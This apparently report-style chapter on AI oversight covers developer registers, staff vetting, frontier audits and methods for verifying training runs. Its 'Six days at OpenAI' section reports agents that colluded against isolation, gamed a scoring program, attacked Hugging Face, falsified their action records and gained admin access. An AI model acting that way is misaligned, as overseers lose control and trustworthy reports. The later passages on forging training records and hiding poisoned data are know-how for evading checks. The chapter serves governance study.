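A register requires developers to sign up themselves, so it can include companies that own their chips. The newest is New York's, created under the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models that resembles California's SB 53 but adds registration. The state opened its portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large developers have to register by 1 January 2027.

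National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains which developers count as large. The developer must have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and it and its affiliates must together have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It can be headquartered anywhere, as long as it develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York.

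The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) gives the text of the ownership rules. A private company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is traded on a stock exchange, the developer lists only owners of 50% or more, and many such companies will have none. Developers renew their disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if the ownership of the model or anything else important changes.

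New York's ownership test for private companies is stricter than the 25% threshold in Egan and Heim's scheme, and the list of past owners makes it harder for an unwelcome investor to avoid disclosure by selling just before the filing. But New York's test covers only ownership stakes, whereas Egan and Heim's scheme also covers substantial control, so a lender that could dictate the company's decisions might not appear in New York's records. A well-funded new developer with no revenue would not appear either, even if a foreign state funded it entirely.

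The section does not require anyone to verify what a developer files. The state can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or correct false information. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company on the register. The Act's larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, are for other failures, such as not reporting a safety incident. The Paypers (2026) reports that the state may also act against developers that do not register, but that a spokesperson would not explain how. The new office in charge hired its first full-time employee only in September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

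In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission if it trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's figure. The 30,000 example chips would reach that in under ten days. Article 52 of the EU AI Act gives the developer two weeks after it meets the threshold or knows that it will, so a developer planning a large run should give notice before the run finishes. The Commission then publishes a list of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for those capable enough to cause large-scale harm.

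Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires developers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before they put a general-purpose model on the market. The representative keeps the model's technical documents for the authorities and answers their questions. If it believes the developer is breaking the Act, it has to resign and tell the authorities why. This gives European officials somebody within reach of their own courts, even when the developer is in California or Hangzhou. Developers of open-source models do not need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

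China registers AI services rather than training runs. Its 2023 rules apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, which publishes the names of approved services and the companies responsible for them. The assessment largely covers the model's output, including on politics. Developers that use a model only internally do not have to file.

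| | New York | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to register | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Developers above 10^25 operations | Companies offering the public a service that could influence opinion |
| What the register covers | The company and its owners | The model | The service and its algorithm |
| What the public can see | Developers that have filed | Models with systemic risk | Approved services and the companies behind them |
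| Penalty for staying out | $1,000 a day | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Suspension of the service |

The ministry's official could look up her developer in all three and still not learn who owns it. Only New York asks for a list of owners, and its law requires the office to publish only the names of the developers that have filed. She would do better to request a copy of the disclosure statement as a condition of the tender. A developer that has already given the list to New York can hardly claim that providing it again is too much work, and if it gives the ministry a different list, it has lied to either the ministry or New York.

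Her reseller and the software firm that fine-tuned the model will probably be missing from the New York and EU registers, because neither has trained anything near the thresholds.

### The people who can change a model

An owner can turn a developer against its customers, and an engineer who can edit the training data may be able to do so alone. A developer therefore has to decide whom to hire and what each employee can access.

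Vetting means checking a person's identity, work history, finances and outside ties before hiring, and sometimes again later. Vetting has the same weakness as the ministry's lenient test. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, two of whom secretly work for somebody else, and its vetting flags half of such infiltrators and 5% of honest employees. With these invented numbers, it would flag one infiltrator and about 100 honest employees. If the developer dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose many good staff and still employ the other infiltrator.

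Vetting is still worth doing for the few dozen people with the most access, where a company can investigate every flag properly. For everyone else, limits on access probably achieve more. A developer can require a second person to approve any change to the training data, code or weights, and can keep a log that the person making the change cannot edit. If the system picks the approver at random, either of the two infiltrators has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting the other. The approval rule has to bind executives too, or an infiltrator needs only to persuade one of them to waive it.

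Supervision helps only if the supervisors understand the work. ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* recounts how Microsoft used engineers in China to service the Defense Department's computer systems for nearly a decade. The department required people who handled sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft got around this with "digital escorts", supervisors in the United States who were supposed to monitor the foreign engineers. ProPublica found that the escorts often lacked the expertise to supervise people with far more advanced technical skills.

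A security plan that Microsoft submitted in 2025 did not mention its operations in China or any foreign engineers. Microsoft says it had told the Pentagon about the escorts and had trained the escorts to protect sensitive data, while top officials say they learned of the programme from ProPublica. In July 2025, Microsoft promised to stop using engineers in China for this work, and Congress later banned access to the Pentagon's cloud systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

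ProPublica's report describes an opportunity for spying but no proven theft, and the engineers were maintaining cloud systems, not training a model. The escorts' problem would be worse in training, because an engineer can at least read a software change, while a reviewer who has to approve a few million new training documents can't read them all and could easily miss the few hundred that Anthropic's researchers needed for a backdoor.

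A developer's statement that it vets its staff is of little use to the ministry. The ministry could instead ask how many people can change the model's weights without anyone else's approval. A careful developer should know the number, and an auditor could later check it.

### Privacy, nationality, cost and borders

All these records contain information that people and companies would prefer to keep private. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs only billing data and company details that customers already give their banks, so nobody has to look at a customer's code or training data. This is a good answer for the company's secrets but a weaker one for its owners, whose home addresses and birth dates would end up with every provider that served the company. Protecting privacy this way also means that providers don't learn what the customer is building.

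The risk of discrimination is harder to dismiss. Egan and Heim's warning signs range from specific ones, such as a company's presence on a US sanctions list, to much looser ones, such as internet traffic from a country of concern or a manager's current affiliation with a research institution there. A match would lead to a report, not an automatic refusal. But a provider that risks a fine for serving the wrong customer, and faces no penalty for refusing a legitimate one, will probably turn away some honest companies with Chinese managers. A fairer rule would give refused customers a reason and a way to appeal. The November rule avoids part of the problem because it depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, not on anyone's nationality.

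Nationality is also a poor guide to which staff pose a danger. An American who takes money from a foreign government would pass a citizenship check, and so would one who wants a model to favour his own chief executive. Giving everyone with the same access the same checks would be fairer and would catch more of the people a developer should worry about.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, which is a discouraging precedent for compute checks. They expect compute checks to be far cheaper because a handful of large providers would check a small number of customers. That seems right for a threshold near the frontier, but the limit of about 750 chips will cover many more data centres, each of which must trace its customers' ownership up to the ultimate parent. The registers cost little by comparison. New York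 has budgeted $10.4 million for its law, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, and will charge developers for the running costs.

National borders limit these checks the most. If only American providers check their customers, those who dislike the checks can rent elsewhere. Egan and Heim feared that US companies would then lose business and the government would lose track of the customers. They hoped for an international body like the one that sets anti-money-laundering standards. The United States has so far relied more on pressure. The November rule applies to American chips in data centres around the world, and the bureau says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. This pressure can work as long as other countries need the chips, but a developer that trains on Chinese chips in its own data centre in China leaves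 no record with any American company.

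## Inspection: audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies

If the ministry's official asks how many people can change the model's weights without anyone else's approval, the developer may well answer that no employee can. An auditor could check that answer once for all the customers by examining the developer's change logs, access lists and working habits.

Brundage and colleagues proposed a system for such audits in January 2026. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI developers and would gain from more demand for audits, but they say openly that a quick audit can establish little.

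### What auditors would examine

They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead. Auditors may study the public model and miss a riskier one that only staff use. They may test a model with one set of filters while customers get another. They may find that a model refuses harmful requests in a chat but miss that it carries them out when other software gives it the task in small steps. Or they may find that the service customers use is well protected but never check the machines that store the weights, which are what the official asked about.

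The audits would cover deliberate misuse of models, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. In each area, auditors would compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law, and industry best practice.

Auditors need versions of the model without safety filters, to see what happens if the filters fail, as well as training records, incident reports and interviews with staff. They also need an account of how the company uses its chips, since unexplained use could mean an undisclosed training run. To protect trade secrets, auditors could work in the company's offices on its equipment, with only some of the team seeing the most sensitive material. Companies already make similar arrangements for financial auditors and potential buyers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditors to count that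 against it.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can last three weeks or several years, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help customers know which kind they are reading about. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | What auditors still take on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
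| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company says about its practices | Feasible already |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | That the parts they sampled are typical and nobody is deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and the hardware is sound | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
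| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Very little | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

An AAL-1 audit would barely test the claim that no employee can alter the weights alone. The auditors would have access to several versions of the model, an organisation chart and some internal documents. They could read the rule that two people must approve every change, ask the head of security how it works, and notice if it exempts executives. But they would mostly have to trust that staff follow the rule.

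At AAL-2, auditors would look for evidence that staff follow the rule. They could take 200 entries from the log of changes to the weights, check that each has two approvers, and ask engineers what they do when something breaks overnight. If the log has 10,000 entries and staff skipped the second approval for 1% of them, the sample would have an 87% chance of including at least one of those entries. If an infiltrator skipped it once, the chance would be 2%, or zero if he also kept the change out of the log. AAL-2 is therefore much better at detecting carelessness than deliberate violations. Auditors would also use fingerprints to confirm that customers get the model that was examined.

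AAL-3 auditors would stay for years and could investigate any system or decision. They would see changes as they happened and could compare each new version's checksum with the approvals, so an unlogged change would show up as a version with no matching approval. They could also ask an engineer, working alone, to try to alter a test copy. A company could still deceive them by tampering with their monitoring software.

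AAL-4 is for a company with large resources that is actively trying to cheat. Several separately chosen teams would make unannounced visits, use hardware that can prove what software it has run, and hire people to attack the checks. They would test whether somebody who controlled both the log and the building could still change the weights unnoticed. Brundage and colleagues think that countries may need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China. It could still miss a way of cheating that nobody had thought of, or a small but important act such as carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

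"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The ministry would learn little about its question from an audit below AAL-2.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their visit to OpenAI's offices was meant to last two days. The investigators reported gaps in their data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days.

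*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents separate hacking exercises, some of which were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many worked together on ways to fool the program that scored the exercises, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though the investigators found only small trials of this. The agents expected the scorer to read those records, but OpenAI had never set up such a check.

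The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data. To test whether OpenAI had given them enough, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. Any auditor who depends on a company for documents could use the same check.

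Wijk and colleagues could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR believes that a thorough investigation needs access to every model involved, so that investigators can try to reproduce the behaviour, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. Wijk's team had neither. The seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned repairs would work. The team also did not check OpenAI's own report on the incident, so their findings do not confirm it.

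Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts in the time available, because many ran to millions of tokens. At an assumed 2 million tokens each, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years. The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although the same model had run about 5% of the agents in the incident. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them deliberately. Relying on the audited company's product also makes an auditor less independent, even if someone else pays for the audit.

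METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators say that, apart from the cuts they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit they worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission makes the report easier to believe, but it also shows that an unpaid evaluator can still depend on a company's goodwill.

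In a comment on the website LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents.

The incident also suggests that the official should reword her question to cover AI agents as well as people. OpenAI has said that by 19 July its agents had obtained administrator permissions on one of the company's computer clusters. That is not the same as being able to change a model's weights, but a developer could truthfully say that no employee can alter the weights alone even if an AI agent can.

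### Evaluators with company laptops

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced models and promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow. CNBC (2026) points out that these promises did not specify who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

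Anthropic soon announced an arrangement with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, and said it would pay for the work. Its talks with nonprofits took longer. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. But evaluators may need to disclose those secrets to explain a risk.

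On 15 October, Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

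Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate tier of evaluators, who will see more than SecureBio does and can publish without approval. A customer who reads that outside evaluators reviewed a model should find out which terms applied.

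METR's position as an outside evaluator has improved a great deal. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit, because METR had signed confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received the unredacted text and an internal critique, and it interviewed key employees. That review was still limited to a report Anthropic had written, but METR can now write its own.

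Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from security specialists. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the decision the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomed it, but objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners. Anthropic also chose METR itself, which banks cannot do with their examiners.

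Six people may be too few to audit Anthropic, but they could probably answer the official's question about the weights if Anthropic's risk assessors can see the change logs. They do not need to know a model's architecture to find out who approves changes to it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI said on 9 October that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It said so in a statement defending its dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, and Balesni says he also worked on the investigation.

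In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He adds that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that other employees who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups could be next.

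OpenAI gives a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It says that all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, that its investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond what they describe in their open letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also says it will keep working with outside safety organisations, as the letter asked. The blogger thezvi criticises the company in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but also quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which people familiar with the matter said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with a safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

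OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to investigators can break a confidentiality rule while doing that job, and a company may enforce such a rule more strictly against people who have criticised it.

The dismissals could make evaluators' work harder in either case. Balesni says that former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their phones for messages to outsiders. An auditor at AAL-2 needs engineers to explain how they really work, and frightened engineers will probably just repeat the official policy.

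Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels through which employees can report problems and, at AAL-4, rewards for people who reveal hidden computing or theft. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks, which should make it clearer to them what they may say.

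Whistleblower protection needs limits, because a developer must be able to dismiss someone who leaks customer data or sells model weights. A developer could give staff a written list of what they may tell evaluators. If it then dismissed someone who had worked with evaluators, an independent reviewer could examine the evidence in confidence. OpenAI could have shown such a reviewer its case against the three researchers without publishing it.

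### Who pays, and who is available

Auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may start approving everything. Brundage and colleagues say this happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. Making the fee independent of the result does not solve the problem, because the auditor still wants the next contract. Other professions limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Such a limit would be hard to apply in AI because there are so few large developers, and an auditor with five equal clients gets 20% of its income from each.

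Someone other than the audited company could pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and business customers in high-risk sectors. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits because they lose money when an auditor misses a risk. However, a policy caps the insurer's loss, so the insurer would care less about a catastrophe than the public does. Brundage and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend any one of these funding options. Anthropic pays Faculty directly for now but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

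METR relies on donations. CNBC reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. This funding makes it less dependent on developers' money, but it still needs their permission to enter, and only a legal right of access would change that.

There are also too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on the safety of frontier AI. METR has fewer than 50 employees. Governments also publish little of what their institutes find. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, combining small specialist groups with large accounting firms, and accrediting people for particular skills. They also worry that small auditors will refuse to examine the riskiest companies for fear of lawsuits.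 They would give limited legal protection to auditors who follow good practice, as long as someone remains liable for any harm.

More auditors with more access would give spies more people to target. The evaluator METR has disclosed that it had two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer can reduce this risk by having evaluators work only on the developer's equipment.

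### Who checks the auditors

After the accounting scandal at Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI. It would accredit auditors, repeat some of their work to check it, and withdraw accreditation from those who do poor work. The government would approve its standards, and many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and the auditing industries.

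In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported. One creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government licenses to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The idea came from the policy nonprofit Fathom. The other bill, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors. A registry helps customers find out who an auditor is, but somebody still has to inspect the audits. Likewise, the duties in Illinois's law on frontier developers, SB 315, are worth little if nobody checks the people who certify that developers have met them.

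In July 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bring independent verification organisations into federal law. Fathom helped draft the bill. The group's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and approve whatever they are shown.

The White House has so far preferred a voluntary accord, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in late September. The one-page accord makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely and encourages companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that hired a lenient auditor could still say it had kept to the accord.

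Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a stronger arrangement in July. TechCentral describes it as a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices US stockbrokers under government supervision. AI developers would pay for it, but independent experts would have a majority on its board. At first, developers would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

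The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI backed the plan, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Amodei had argued in June for a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects that standards are only suggestions as long as compliance is voluntary. Hassabis does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

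His testing body would check models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, but not who can alter them, so it would not answer the official's question about the weights. The proposal from Brundage and colleagues fits her needs better because their auditors would examine the company as well as the model.

Brundage and colleagues advise governments to require audits when they buy AI, so the ministry could make an AAL-2 report a condition of its tender without waiting for a new institution. This might exclude Chinese developers, since Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese systems that outsiders had tested before release. She should read what the audit report says about scope, refused access, redactions and payment before she reads its conclusions. It will probably cover only the original developer, so the software firm that fine-tuned the model will need a separate check.

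## Technical verification: checking how a model was trained

An auditor who reads a developer's training records still has to decide whether they are genuine. Suppose the ministry's developer says it trained a model on the data and with the amount of computing it declared. Testers rely on that claim when they search the data for material that might have taught the model something dangerous, and officials rely on it to determine which legal thresholds apply. If the claim is false, the testers may be searching the wrong data.

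The developer probably won't give the ministry its data or weights. Even if it did, repeating the whole training run would cost as much as the original, and even a faithful repeat can produce different weights, as Aguirre and Millet explained. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check small parts of the training, or to have the hardware keep records that the developer cannot alter.

### Rerunning samples of the training

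Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that a developer record its training as it goes, so that a checker can later repeat parts of it. They had disputes over ownership in mind, but the method also suits the developer's claim about data and computing. It works like this:

1. The developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. It also notes its settings and which examples it used between one checkpoint and the next.
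2. It computes checksums of the examples, encrypts the record so that only the checker can read it, and publishes it with a signature and a date. After that, it cannot change the record unnoticed.
3. The checker tests whether the first checkpoint looks random, because training from scratch starts with random weights. If the developer started from an existing model, it has to supply a record for that model too.
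4. The checker chooses some intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, and repeats the training with the recorded examples and settings.
5. If the result differs from the next checkpoint by more than an agreed tolerance, the checker rejects the record.

The number of computing operations can be calculated from the size of the model and the number of examples, so a genuine record supports both parts of the claim. Jia and colleagues suggest that the checker select the intervals in which the weights changed most, because a forger would probably have to make some large jumps.

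The third step prevents a company from presenting someone else's finished model as its own random starting point. In tests on two image-recognition models, the weights stopped looking random after an average of seven training steps in one and a single step in the other. The third step also means that the software firm that fine-tuned the ministry's model could not prove much by itself and would need a record from the original developer as well as its own.

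### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it gets 1.00, and adding another 0.004 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. AI chips split each calculation among thousands of parallel processes, and different types of chip split it differently. Each training step builds on the last, so tiny rounding differences grow.

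Jia and colleagues measured this growth on a scale where 1 is the difference between two separately trained models. Repeating a single training step of the smaller image model produced a difference of about 0.001. Repeating the whole training with the same data, data order and starting weights produced a difference of about 0.95, so by this measure even an honest developer's rerun looked almost like an unrelated model. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced the difference to about 0.57, but made training slower and the model less accurate.

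Checking short intervals avoids most of the problem. Checkpoints saved once per pass through the data were close enough together, and developers often save them that often anyway. But the checker still has to tolerate some difference, which a dishonest developer could exploit.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove the differences that arise when the trainer and the checker use different chips. Both calculate with more digits than they need and then round, which nearly always gives them the same number. When a result lies close to the midpoint between two rounded numbers, one chip may round up and the other down, so the trainer records which way it rounded and the checker rounds the same way.

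This gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip, both for training an image model with 23 million parameters and for fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and checking took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

Exact matches also make disputes easier to settle. The trainer and the checker can compare checksums from the middle of their runs, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With 18,000 recorded steps, they would need about 15 comparisons to find the step where they diverged, and a judge could then repeat only that step. However, the checker must first repeat the whole training run. Frontier training is also spread across many machines, and Srivastava and colleagues left adapting the method to such training for later work.

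### Forged records

According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), later researchers found ways to forge proofs of learning with little computation. A developer might, for example, join the beginning of an honest training run to the end of another that used undeclared data. Or it might work backwards from the finished weights and invent examples that seem to lead to them.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed two defences. The first calculates the starting weights and the order of the examples from a checksum of the whole dataset. Changing even one example completely changes both, so a developer cannot easily invent data to fit weights it already has.

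The second defence relies on the fact that a language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. This advantage fades as training continues. The checker samples the examples that the developer claims to have used in each interval and tests whether the next checkpoint shows the advantage on them. If it doesn't, the developer may have made up the checkpoint or skipped the examples.

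Choi and colleagues tried this on a GPT-2 model that they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and on published models with up to 1 billion parameters. By testing only 1% of the examples, they could detect invented checkpoints and intervals in which the developer had skipped some of the data. They estimated that the new tests cost 1.3% as much as training. For the example $139 million run, that would be about $1.8 million, not counting any training the checker reran.

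The tests are much worse at detecting extra data. A checker cannot test whether a model remembers a document the checker does not know about. A rerun can reveal the addition because the weights will not match, but only if the checker reruns the affected interval. If a developer tampers with one of 18 intervals, a checker who reruns two at random has an 11% chance of catching it. Large additions change the weights enough to attract attention, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few intervals would go undetected. They also say that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, and that it does not apply to reinforcement learning, the form of post-training that rewards desired outputs, because the training data do not exist in advance.

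The method is therefore better at catching a developer that exaggerates how much training it did than at catching one that hides a few thousand poisoned documents, although the hidden documents are the greater danger to the ministry.

### Keeping the weights and data secret

The checker in these schemes sees the developer's weights and at least some of its data. Encryption protects them on the way to the checker, but *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would license training data, points out that the checker has to decrypt the weights to rerun anything.

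In principle, a developer could provide a cryptographic proof that reveals neither, as provable inference does for a model's answers. Training is far harder to prove. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a model with only 10 million parameters. Their own method took about six seconds for a comparable step.

Another option is to let a trusted service do the training. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and settings, and the service trains the model and issues a signed record with checksums of all inputs and outputs. Anyone can later compare the files with the record. The prototype handles only simple tasks with tables and images, and its users have to trust whoever runs the service.

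*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for scientific research, reduces how much a scientist who trains a model has to store. The scientist combines the checksums of all the checkpoints from one pass through the data into a single code and records it. She then keeps only the intervals that the checker selects for rerunning. A statistical test that uses no checkpoints screens every submission first. A large developer would also have less to store under this framework, but a checker would still need to see the selected intervals.

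### Records kept by the chips

A developer can leave a training run out of its records. Chips could make this harder by keeping records themselves. Some already offer attestation, which means the hardware can produce signed statements, such as one about the model it has loaded. Srivastava and colleagues warn that attestation fails if an attacker extracts the secret key from even one chip.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes adding physical inspections for this reason. Each chip's built-in software would occasionally, at random moments, store a checksum of the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer would later have to produce a training record that leads to those weights. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, read the checksums and look for signs of tampering. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret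 stock.

Inspectors could catch a very large training run by checking relatively few chips. Shavit calculated that if an owner had 100,000 of the example chips and a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run well above the limit. He also estimated that catching runs of about 10^25 operations anywhere in a world with 10 million faster chips would take about 232,000 inspections a year. That would require 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

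Shavit presented a design with several unsolved problems. A chip cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use when he wrote, and many lacked the necessary security features.

A separate device beside each chip could do some of the same work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a "guarantee processor" that would encrypt the chip's data, count its operations and record checksums of the training data. The processor would erase its secret keys if someone tried to open it. The paper also discusses chips that would not start a large training run until every party to an agreement had signed its approval, but no prototype of that system exists.

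### Six layers of verification

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues considered how these methods could work between rival governments. A government would have to establish that the other side produced its declared models as it said, that those models comply with the agreed rules, that the other side did no undeclared work in its known data centres, and that it has no hidden ones. The developer's claim about data and computing falls under the first of these.

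Baker and colleagues reviewed earlier research, interviewed 18 experts and identified six layers of verification. Each could eventually cover all four points.

| Layer | What the checker has to trust | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's design, supplier and keys | Some versions are already common | Openly vetted designs in leading chips, and software that identifies the code, model and data |
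| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | The devices, and that no data bypass them | Some existing equipment may be suitable | Devices that both sides have vetted, and a way to match the data to declared work |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | The sensors, and the secure chips that analyse the readings | Some existing equipment may be suitable | Good estimates of normal power use, tamper-proof enclosures and better tests for forged records |
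| Whistleblower programmes | That someone who knows of a violation will report it | Precedents in other fields | Protection and rewards for AI staff |
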